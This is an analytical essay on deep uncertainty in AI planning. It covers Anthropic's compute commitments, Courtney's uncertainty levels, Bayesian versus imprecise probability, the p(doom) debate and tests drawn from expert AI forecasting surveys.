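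Anthropic's stated policy is to buy an amount it could pay for even in the "10th percentile" scenario, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes Amodei. This is a sensible aim, but the percentile sounds more exact than it can be. Three years of tenfold growth provide only three observations, all from good years, so they give almost no information about what a bad year would look like.

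### The commitments in the prospectus

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, published in October 2026, showed how much computing power the company had committed to buy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, compared first-half revenue of $16.28 billion with at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. At that pace, Anthropic's revenue would take more than fourteen years to add up to $475 billion. Chip leases brought the total commitments to as much as $750 billion. By 10 November, the company had raised its stated purchase and lease commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

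The payment dates make these totals less alarming. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would earn in those first twelve months at different growth rates. It starts from the third quarter of 2026 and assumes steady quarterly growth.

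| Change in revenue over the year | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Revenue per dollar of commitments due |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $45 billion | $0.63 |
| No change | $68 billion | $0.96 |
| Doubles | $107 billion | $1.51 |
| Grows fivefold | $205 billion | $2.90 |
| Grows tenfold | $349 billion | $4.93 |

Anthropic could survive a year without growth. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its November share sale raised another $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

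Four years without growth would be much worse. Revenue would total about $288 billion by the end of 2030, $163 billion less than the commitments due by then. Covering the gap would use up most of the company's money before it had paid any salaries. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 21% a year to cover these commitments. The company told investors that it currently earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. To maintain that ratio on the contracts already signed, revenue would have to grow about 56% a year.

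Both rates are far below recent growth, so the company seems to have kept a wide margin for error. But the calculation leaves out any computing power it has yet to order. It also leaves out an estimated $150–175 billion of payments that Anthropic excludes from its stated total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). And customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can get out of its commitments. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or cancel with little or no notice.

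### Which purchases are options and which are big bets?

Most of the commitments are big bets. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, but a late delivery gives it no right to withdraw.

Whether renting is more flexible than building depends on the lease, because a tenant who can't leave has made much the same bet as an owner. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. Some of its power contracts run for twenty years, about four times as long as its chip leases.

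The clearest option is Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion of computing power a month until May 2029. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could stop paying after three months and save most of the $45 billion the full contract would cost. But SpaceX can also leave, and would be most tempted to when computing power is scarce and other customers offer more, which is also when Anthropic would need the capacity.

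Short-term rental also works like an option, and it is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $5.0 billion of computing costs under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that the company listed these costs first among the reasons for its $567 million operating loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. Anthropic's caution about long contracts in 2025 may therefore have cost it a lot in 2026, though much less than ordering for tenfold growth could have cost in a bad year.

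Anthropic also offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years. This is closer to insurance than to a no-regrets move, since the company would earn less from these customers if demand and prices stayed high. Making its models cheaper to run is closer to a no-regrets move, because it saves money if demand is weak and frees scarce chips if demand is strong.

None of this fits the posture of reserving the right to play very well. Courtney and colleagues describe that posture as making small investments that let a company wait. A company that wants to keep training leading AI models can't wait this way, because a few years without enough computing power would leave it with models that few customers want. Even Anthropic, whose approach Amodei calls cautious, has committed $900 billion.

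### Courtney's levels for demand, rivals and automated research

**Next year's demand is at Courtney's level 3.** The most important variable is revenue growth, and there are no natural scenarios within its range. The bounds have to be wide because growth has varied so much. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Continued for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue more than thirtyfold and the second less than fivefold. Amodei's range failed, which is a reason to widen the bounds, but the question stays at level 3 because everyone still knows what to measure. For a smaller decision, such as how many chips to rent short-term next month, the same demand may be at level 1.

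**Rivals' spending is mostly at level 1 for 2027 and at level 2 after that.** Courtney and colleagues use competitors' plans for new plants as a standard case of level 2, because a paper company can't tell whether its rival will build a plant. AI companies can see much more, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish their spending plans. The four raised their plans for 2026 by only about 12–15% during the year, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September. Anthropic would probably order the same amount of computing power whether the four spent $950 billion or $1.1 trillion in 2027. Three of them also supply Anthropic, so part of their spending is a response to its orders.

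From 2028, the question is whether investors will keep funding new computing capacity. If they do, rivals will keep building and Anthropic will have to keep up. If they stop, some competitors may have to sell computing power cheaply or leave the market, and long contracts at today's prices will look like a mistake. This is a level 2 question because the possible outcomes are distinct and call for different strategies, as they did with the telephone legislation in 1995. Whether there will be a price war would be another. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

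**The outlook for the business after AI can do most research is at level 4.** Several uncertainties would then interact, including how fast AI improves, how quickly competitors catch up and what governments allow. It is unclear even whether Anthropic's computing contracts would gain or lose value. If AI systems do the research, computing power could become the scarcest input in the economy, and a contract signed in 2026 would be a bargain. But the same systems might find ways to do the work with far fewer chips, or design chips that make the old ones nearly worthless.

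Anthropic is already planning for this, so it can't be left for later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might “imminently” meet its own definition of AI-driven acceleration in progress. About half of the commitments it has signed fall due after 2030, and it may not be able to say what it will be selling by then.

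An investor can still reason backwards by asking whether a company with $68 billion of annualised revenue will plausibly grow by 56% a year until the end of 2030, and which companies of that size have ever done so. A biotechnology investor can look up thousands of earlier drug projects, but a fair comparison for an AI firm is hard to find because no industry has yet automated its own research.

### Harm to people outside the company

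Courtney's scale was designed to help a company make money, and the level of a decision depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and a hidden flaw might do $50 billion of damage to people who are not its customers. If the developer would never have to pay for the damage, it earns $2 billion either way, so its decision is at level 1 and the release counts as a no-regrets move. A regulator who includes the damage faces two very different outcomes and may have no idea of the odds.

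Lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear some of the damage, but it can't pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Options can also leave others with the loss. A 90-day exit clause, for example, protects Anthropic by passing the loss from unused chips to SpaceX. A shaping strategy doesn't reduce uncertainty for everyone either. When FedEx introduced overnight delivery, United Parcel Service's managers had to work out whether it would succeed and whether they would have to copy it. A company that automates AI research could create much greater uncertainty for governments and workers, who had no part in the decision.

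Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty doesn't settle how much weight outsiders' interests should get. Courtney's scale doesn't account for disagreement over such weights, whereas the 2019 policy scale treats them as a separate source of uncertainty.

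Governments can still use the scale if they assign two levels to each decision, one for the company's profit and one for the effects on everyone else. Anthropic's computing contracts up to 2030 are at level 3 for their effect on profit, but already at level 4 for their effect on the public if the computing power makes it possible to automate AI research.

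## Can every question be given a probability?

Every scale of uncertainty described so far assumes that people can sometimes list the possible outcomes without being able to say how likely they are. Bayesians, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, reject that assumption. They hold that anyone with an opinion about a question already has a probability for it, even if they have never worked it out. A forecast of next year's capital spending and a guess about whether alignment methods will keep working are then the same kind of judgment, except that the guess has a wider distribution or changes more when new evidence comes in.

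In the 1920s and 1930s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti measured the strength of a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. If 30 cents seems to you a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, your probability for the event is 30%. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the idea from bets to choices in general. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected value. So a minister who calls the odds of an AI disaster unknowable and then turns down a safety programme has still acted as if the disaster had some probability.

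If everyone must follow Savage's rules, people who say they can't give a question a probability are only unwilling to give one, and there is much less reason to distinguish levels of uncertainty.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do a month of software work on its own by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that it won't.

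1. The analyst should accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AI gets there in time, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't.
2. A bookmaker sells the analyst both tickets for $1.10.
3. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the analyst collects $1 and has lost 10 cents, whatever AI can do by then.

If the two probabilities added up to only 90%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the analyst for 90 cents and collect the dollar. The bookmaker could use similar bets to guarantee a profit if the analyst broke any other basic rule of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Kemeny and Lehman proved separately in 1955 that no set of bets of this kind can guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey the rules.

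An analyst can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The argument also allows any probability, since a forecaster who says 1% is as safe from the bookmaker as one who says 99%, provided each is consistent. And the first step assumes that the analyst will buy and sell at the same price. Someone who knows little about AI might pay at most 20 cents for the first ticket and want at least 70 cents to sell it, and no bookmaker could be sure of a profit from that person either. So the Dutch book argument shows that people who have probabilities must keep them consistent, but not that everyone must have one for every question.

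### Ellsberg's urn and the weight of evidence

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people seem to choose without a single probability in mind. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Somebody draws one marble, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Winning marbles | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
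| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people choose red over blue when offered the first two bets, and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" when offered the last two. Both times they prefer the bet whose chance of winning they know, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers red to blue must think red is more likely than blue. Yellow wins on both of the last two bets, so preferring "blue or yellow" means thinking blue is more likely than red.

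A Bayesian can say that these people are making a mistake. The people betting may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. That suspicion is sensible outside a laboratory, and it would explain their choices without giving up precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that the pattern is common in experiments, though some researchers have found it less often than expected. The urn therefore doesn't settle what a rational person should do, but it does show that people care about how much they know about a probability as well as the probability itself.

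John Maynard Keynes had already named this the "weight" of an argument in 1921. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”* defines weight as the quantity of relevant evidence behind an argument. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds weight. A coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both deserve a 50% probability of heads, but the first probability has much more weight.

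Bayesians have a good answer, which is that weight affects how far the next observation should move the probability. Suppose that, before any tosses, every possible bias of the coin seems equally likely. One head should then raise the probability of a second head from 50% to 67%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, another head should raise it only to 50.5%. But the expected value of a bet on the next toss is the same for an untossed coin as for one with 50 heads in 100 tosses, because the probability of heads is 50% for both.

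### Ranges in place of single numbers

Supporters of imprecise probability replace the single distribution with a set of distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. They sometimes compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

A set of distributions can also express ignorance in a way that a single distribution can't. Suppose an analyst knows only that the length of task AI can manage doubles every 2 to 12 months. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly over that range, there is a 20% chance that the doubling time is under 4 months. But the same range can be described as a rate of 1 to 6 doublings a year, and if the analyst spreads the probability evenly over the rate instead, the chance is 60%. Nothing in the evidence favours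 one description over the other, so an analyst who picks one unintentionally adds information.

The two camps can agree on all the evidence about AI and still give different advice. For example, a government might consider spending $2 billion on a backup research programme that would prevent $4 billion of damage if today's alignment methods fail on more capable systems. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 50%. A Bayesian adviser who puts the chance at 70% expects a benefit of $2.8 billion and recommends the programme. An adviser whose probabilities run from 30% to 95% calculates an expected benefit between $1.2 billion and $3.8 billion, and says the evidence doesn't settle whether to fund it. If the programme would prevent $20 billion of damage instead, it is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 10%, so both advisers recommend it.

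Using a range of probabilities may lead people to turn down a certain profit. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets offered in succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. For someone whose probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The natural rule lets this person accept or decline each bet, so they may decline both, which Elga considers absurd. They could avoid this by always using the middle of the range, 45%, but that amounts to having a single probability.

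The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise probability, accepted that declining both bets can be rational. A planner can more easily avoid declining both by judging them as one package, which is worth $5 at every probability in the range. That works only if somebody considers the two together. A ministry could easily review two programmes at separate meetings and reject both, though one would help if AI progress is fast and the other if it is slow.

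### The dispute over the probability of extinction

The dispute has become heated over AI. Many researchers in the field state a "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

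Their first complaint is that extinction from AI has no reference class, the group of similar past cases that an insurer relies on. People have compared AI to the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Data on the harm AI has done so far have a similar defect. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from AI would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

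A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact cause a global famine, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave. Without cases or a theory, estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median for experienced forecasters was 0.38%.

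A good record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to be ahead on a standard scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but making that many would still take a very long career.

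Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already defended such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. On this view, 50% is a reasonable answer both for a fair coin and for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, just as an expert and a teenager can both say "I'm not sure" about whether God exists. Anyone who wants to know how much thought went into the answer can ask. He also argues that numbers are clearer than words, because "unlikely" could mean either a 5% or a 25% chance of reaching Mars, and a space agency might plan quite differently for each.

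Alexander also writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This has the same problem as the doubling times, because a person who divides the future into extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither would start by giving extinction a probability of one third.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). The post defends probabilities for rare and unique events as useful for policy. According to a summary of it, these probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and they can be used alongside scenario planning. This is right about AI progress, where results arrive every few months, but it applies less to extinction, for the reasons just given.

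A harder objection to the sceptics is that people's decisions can imply a probability even when they refuse to state one. A government that won't spend $1 billion to prevent a loss of $1 trillion is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 0.1%. But the refusal implies only an upper limit, and perhaps not even that, because the government may have been short of money or never have compared the costs and benefits. Savage could derive exact probabilities from people's choices only by assuming that they have a settled preference between every pair of options. Supporters of imprecise probability deny that people must have such preferences to be rational, since a person can be undecided between two options without thinking them equally good.

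The sceptics still need some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against restricting AI development, saying restrictions would probably increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander suggested checking that these policies also help if it is high.

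The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities in principle. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, but object to basing burdensome restrictions on probability estimates that a government couldn't justify to the people who would bear the burden. Alexander says that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about a Mars landing or a president's impeachment.

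Later contributions are mostly about what to ask for instead of, or along with, a p(doom). The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* recommends working on claims that tests can refute, such as the claim that a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is very likely to cause extinction, also advises against using p(doom) and would rather people argued about the underlying factual questions.

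Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, still expresses uncertainty in numbers, but uses more than a single probability. Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know at least one of the six faces has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to state one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

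Lohn applies this to a group of worried forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. They might have evidence worth 0.25 for extinction and 0.75 against it, with nothing left unknown, or evidence worth 0.001 for it and 0.003 against it, with the rest unknown. Both give 25%, since Lohn takes the probability to be the share of the evidence that points to extinction. But in the second case extinction has a plausibility of 0.997, and a little new evidence could change the estimate a lot. If the evidence for extinction rose from 0.001 to 0.002, the estimate would rise from 25% to 40%.

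With this method, experts would have to guess the new quantities too, and different rules for combining their answers can give very different results. Suppose one expert puts 15% of their belief on a catastrophe, another puts 20%, and both put the rest on there being no catastrophe. One rule gives a combined plausibility of about 4% and another gives 32%. Lohn's practical advice, which is easier to follow, is that policymakers who hear a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

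### Do robust plans need hidden probabilities?

Specialists in deep uncertainty avoid the argument in another way, by looking for a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures. They say this requires no probabilities, but the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad question that claim in *Tough enough?* (2020).

Their main example is a study for RAND by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a mixture of the two in 1,611 possible futures. To say that a plan does well in "many" or "most" of these, an analyst has to count them, and counting gives every future the same weight, as a uniform probability distribution does.

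The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. Suppose an AI licensing scheme works acceptably in six of ten futures, and a voluntary code works acceptably only in the other four. If the analyst splits one of those four into five variants, the code works in eight of fourteen futures and the licensing scheme in six. The code now counts as the more robust plan, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

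A defender could count probability distributions instead of futures, and prefer the plan whose expected value is acceptable under more of them. Savage also objected to this. If one of the distributions is correct but nobody knows which, weighting each by its chance of being correct produces a single probability. For example, equal weights on a 20% and a 60% chance of failure give 40%.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the defender could reply that no single distribution is the correct one. The evidence supports only the set as a whole, so a share of the set isn't a probability of anything. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they note that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

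This is a serious problem for any method that ranks plans by counting the futures in which they do acceptably. If a plan does acceptably in every listed future, nobody needs to assign probabilities to those futures. But somebody still has to choose which futures to list, and leaving out a war over Taiwan treats its probability as close to zero.

It is less of a problem for methods that don't rank plans. Helgeson (2018) argues in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that much of this work is about how to set up a decision, and leaves the final choice to other means. In a simplified study of Boston's water supply, analysts first worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would leave the reservoirs unable to meet demand in more than 5% of years. They then had to judge only two possibilities, a climate that is too dry and one that is wet enough. This approach still uses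 probability, but at the end and for one question that matters to the decision.

### How far to trust a stated probability

Planners can use the levels without deciding whether every question can be given a probability, if they treat a level as describing how much to trust a stated probability when making a decision. A Bayesian would take low trust to mean that a little more evidence would change the number a lot, while a supporter of imprecise probability would take it to mean that the range of probabilities is wide. Both can write down "30%" for the question about alignment methods and agree that it is a poor basis for spending $2 billion.

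Under statistical uncertainty, a planner can use the probability directly in an expected-value calculation. Under scenario uncertainty, the planner should first work out the threshold probability at which the best choice would change, then check whether the evidence puts the whole plausible range on one side of it. In the backup programme example, a range of 30% to 95% settles the choice if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 50%, because the range then includes values on both sides. Under recognised ignorance, people can still use a probability to tell colleagues what they think, but they shouldn't base a large decision on it, because it may cover the wrong outcomes.

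The range has to include every probability the evidence leaves open, so it may be wider than the range of published estimates. Forecasters who share a bias can agree and all be wrong. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the estimates are all high enough to justify any safety measure that is worthwhile at a 0.1% risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the true risk could be far below all of those estimates, so even a measure with small drawbacks needs some other benefit to be a safe choice. The experts' estimates fall on both sides of 5%, so they don't settle whether to halt AI development if a halt is worthwhile only above that level of risk.

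## What signs show that an AI question is deeply uncertain?

A stated probability looks the same whether it rests on thousands of past cases or on a guess, so a planner has to check how far to trust it. Seven tests can help. Each checks for a problem with the list of outcomes or with one of the three parts of the definition of deep uncertainty: the model, the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. A positive result is a warning sign, but none of the tests is conclusive, since they can sometimes mistake an ordinary question for a deeply uncertain one or the reverse.

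### Test 1: Would people agree that it had happened?

One test for deep uncertainty is to write down the outcome, think up a few borderline cases, and have people from opposing camps judge separately whether each case counts as that outcome. Disagreement about cases that could easily arise is a sign that the question is deeply uncertain.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can, clearly shows one sign of deep uncertainty, which is that people define the term differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight related definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also separates the date when such a system first exists from the dates when people use it widely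 and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In war games held in 2024, the players' policy advice depended heavily on what they took AGI to mean.

Analysts can nearly always get agreement by narrowing the question, but they may then no longer be answering the planner's question. Forecasting sites have to write criteria that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the sites' dates for AGI earlier than those in surveys, because narrower criteria are easier to meet. A positive result can also mislead, because a vague question may contain a precise one that is easier to forecast. "Will AI be widely used by 2028?" is vague, but the share of firms that pay for AI is fairly easy to forecast. After a positive result, it is worth splitting the question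 into precise ones and running the other tests on each.

### Test 2: Does the choice of model matter more than the numbers inside it?

One test is to calculate the answer under each plausible model, then vary the parameters within each. If the answer changes more between models than within them, that is a sign of deep uncertainty. In the earlier example of AI doing a month of software work, changing the doubling time moved the date by a few months, but replacing the doublings with steady growth moved it by about a year and a half.

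A comparison of existing models can miss a factor that all of them leave out. For example, several studies of Channel Tunnel traffic could have agreed closely because they all left out low-cost airlines.

A wide spread of forecasts within one scenario can also come partly from disagreement about models. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports March 2026 forecasts of the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050. The median was 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 57.0% if it is moderate and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of only about four percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. Within the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 45.5% to 61.0%, almost four times as wide. Each economist has their own idea of how an economy responds to rapid AI progress, so much of that wider range may be structural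 uncertainty rather than evidence that the pace of AI matters less than everything else.

### Test 3: Do equivalent wordings get different answers?

One sign that an AI question is deeply uncertain is that people's answers depend on how it is asked. Similar people are asked the question in two forms that logically require the same answer, and their answers to the two forms differ enough to change a decision.

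The best-known case is a survey from autumn 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked a random subset of 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another random subset of 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

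Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do all occupations by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

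The gap between the answers to the two questions has been more than sixty years in all three rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first round, put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about those jobs may have made people more cautious. People may also have thought more about physical work, or answered about adoption despite being told not to. That last mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they describe the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment.

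The two versions are therefore not perfectly equivalent, and a sceptic could attribute part of the gap to that difference. A second comparison in the same survey is harder to dismiss. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave its probability after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, but the 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which method was more accurate, so they weighted them equally. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057, and a government might prepare quite differently for each of those dates.

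In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called this the most recent large survey of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives newer dates, from April and May, but they come from a different panel, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

Wording can also change an answer because people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites an earlier survey on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the panel that Bouchard criticises, replied that this was mainly a problem of measuring low probabilities. That seems right, and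 such a result is a reason to doubt the survey before drawing conclusions about extinction.

### Test 4: Does expert disagreement survive long argument?

One sign of deep uncertainty is disagreement that persists after people have seen the same evidence, had enough time to consider it, and shown that they can state the other side's case. The remaining disagreement must be large enough that the two sides favour different actions.

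The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, did this for AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project, which recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

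The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists in three seminars. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux here is a question whose answer will be known, usually by 2030, and would change someone's estimate of the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

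Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years in which fewer than a million people survived or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Estimated chance | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
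| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, so four-fifths of it remained. The debate caused little of this narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change that happened outside the project.

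Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well, since at the end each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it well either. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

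The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years as 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

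This is strong evidence that the question is deeply uncertain, with some reservations. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than in a random group of experts. Researchers in other adversarial collaborations also often keep their original views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone had changed their mind, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

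There is also a limit to how much a sceptic can consistently expect their estimate to rise. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance today can't also see a 20% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because that alone would make the average of their possible future estimates at least 0.2%, when it should equal today's 0.1%. They can give that change a chance of at most 10%.

Lohn thinks some of the 250-fold difference may come from imprecise terms rather than different views of the risk. Forecasting results also haven't yet shown which camp to trust. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later.

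### Test 5: Is there a reference class?

A reader can test for deep uncertainty by asking each side to name a group of similar past cases, then finding out how often the event happened in each group. The test points to deep uncertainty if there is no such group, or if several groups give very different rates and there is no good way to choose between them.

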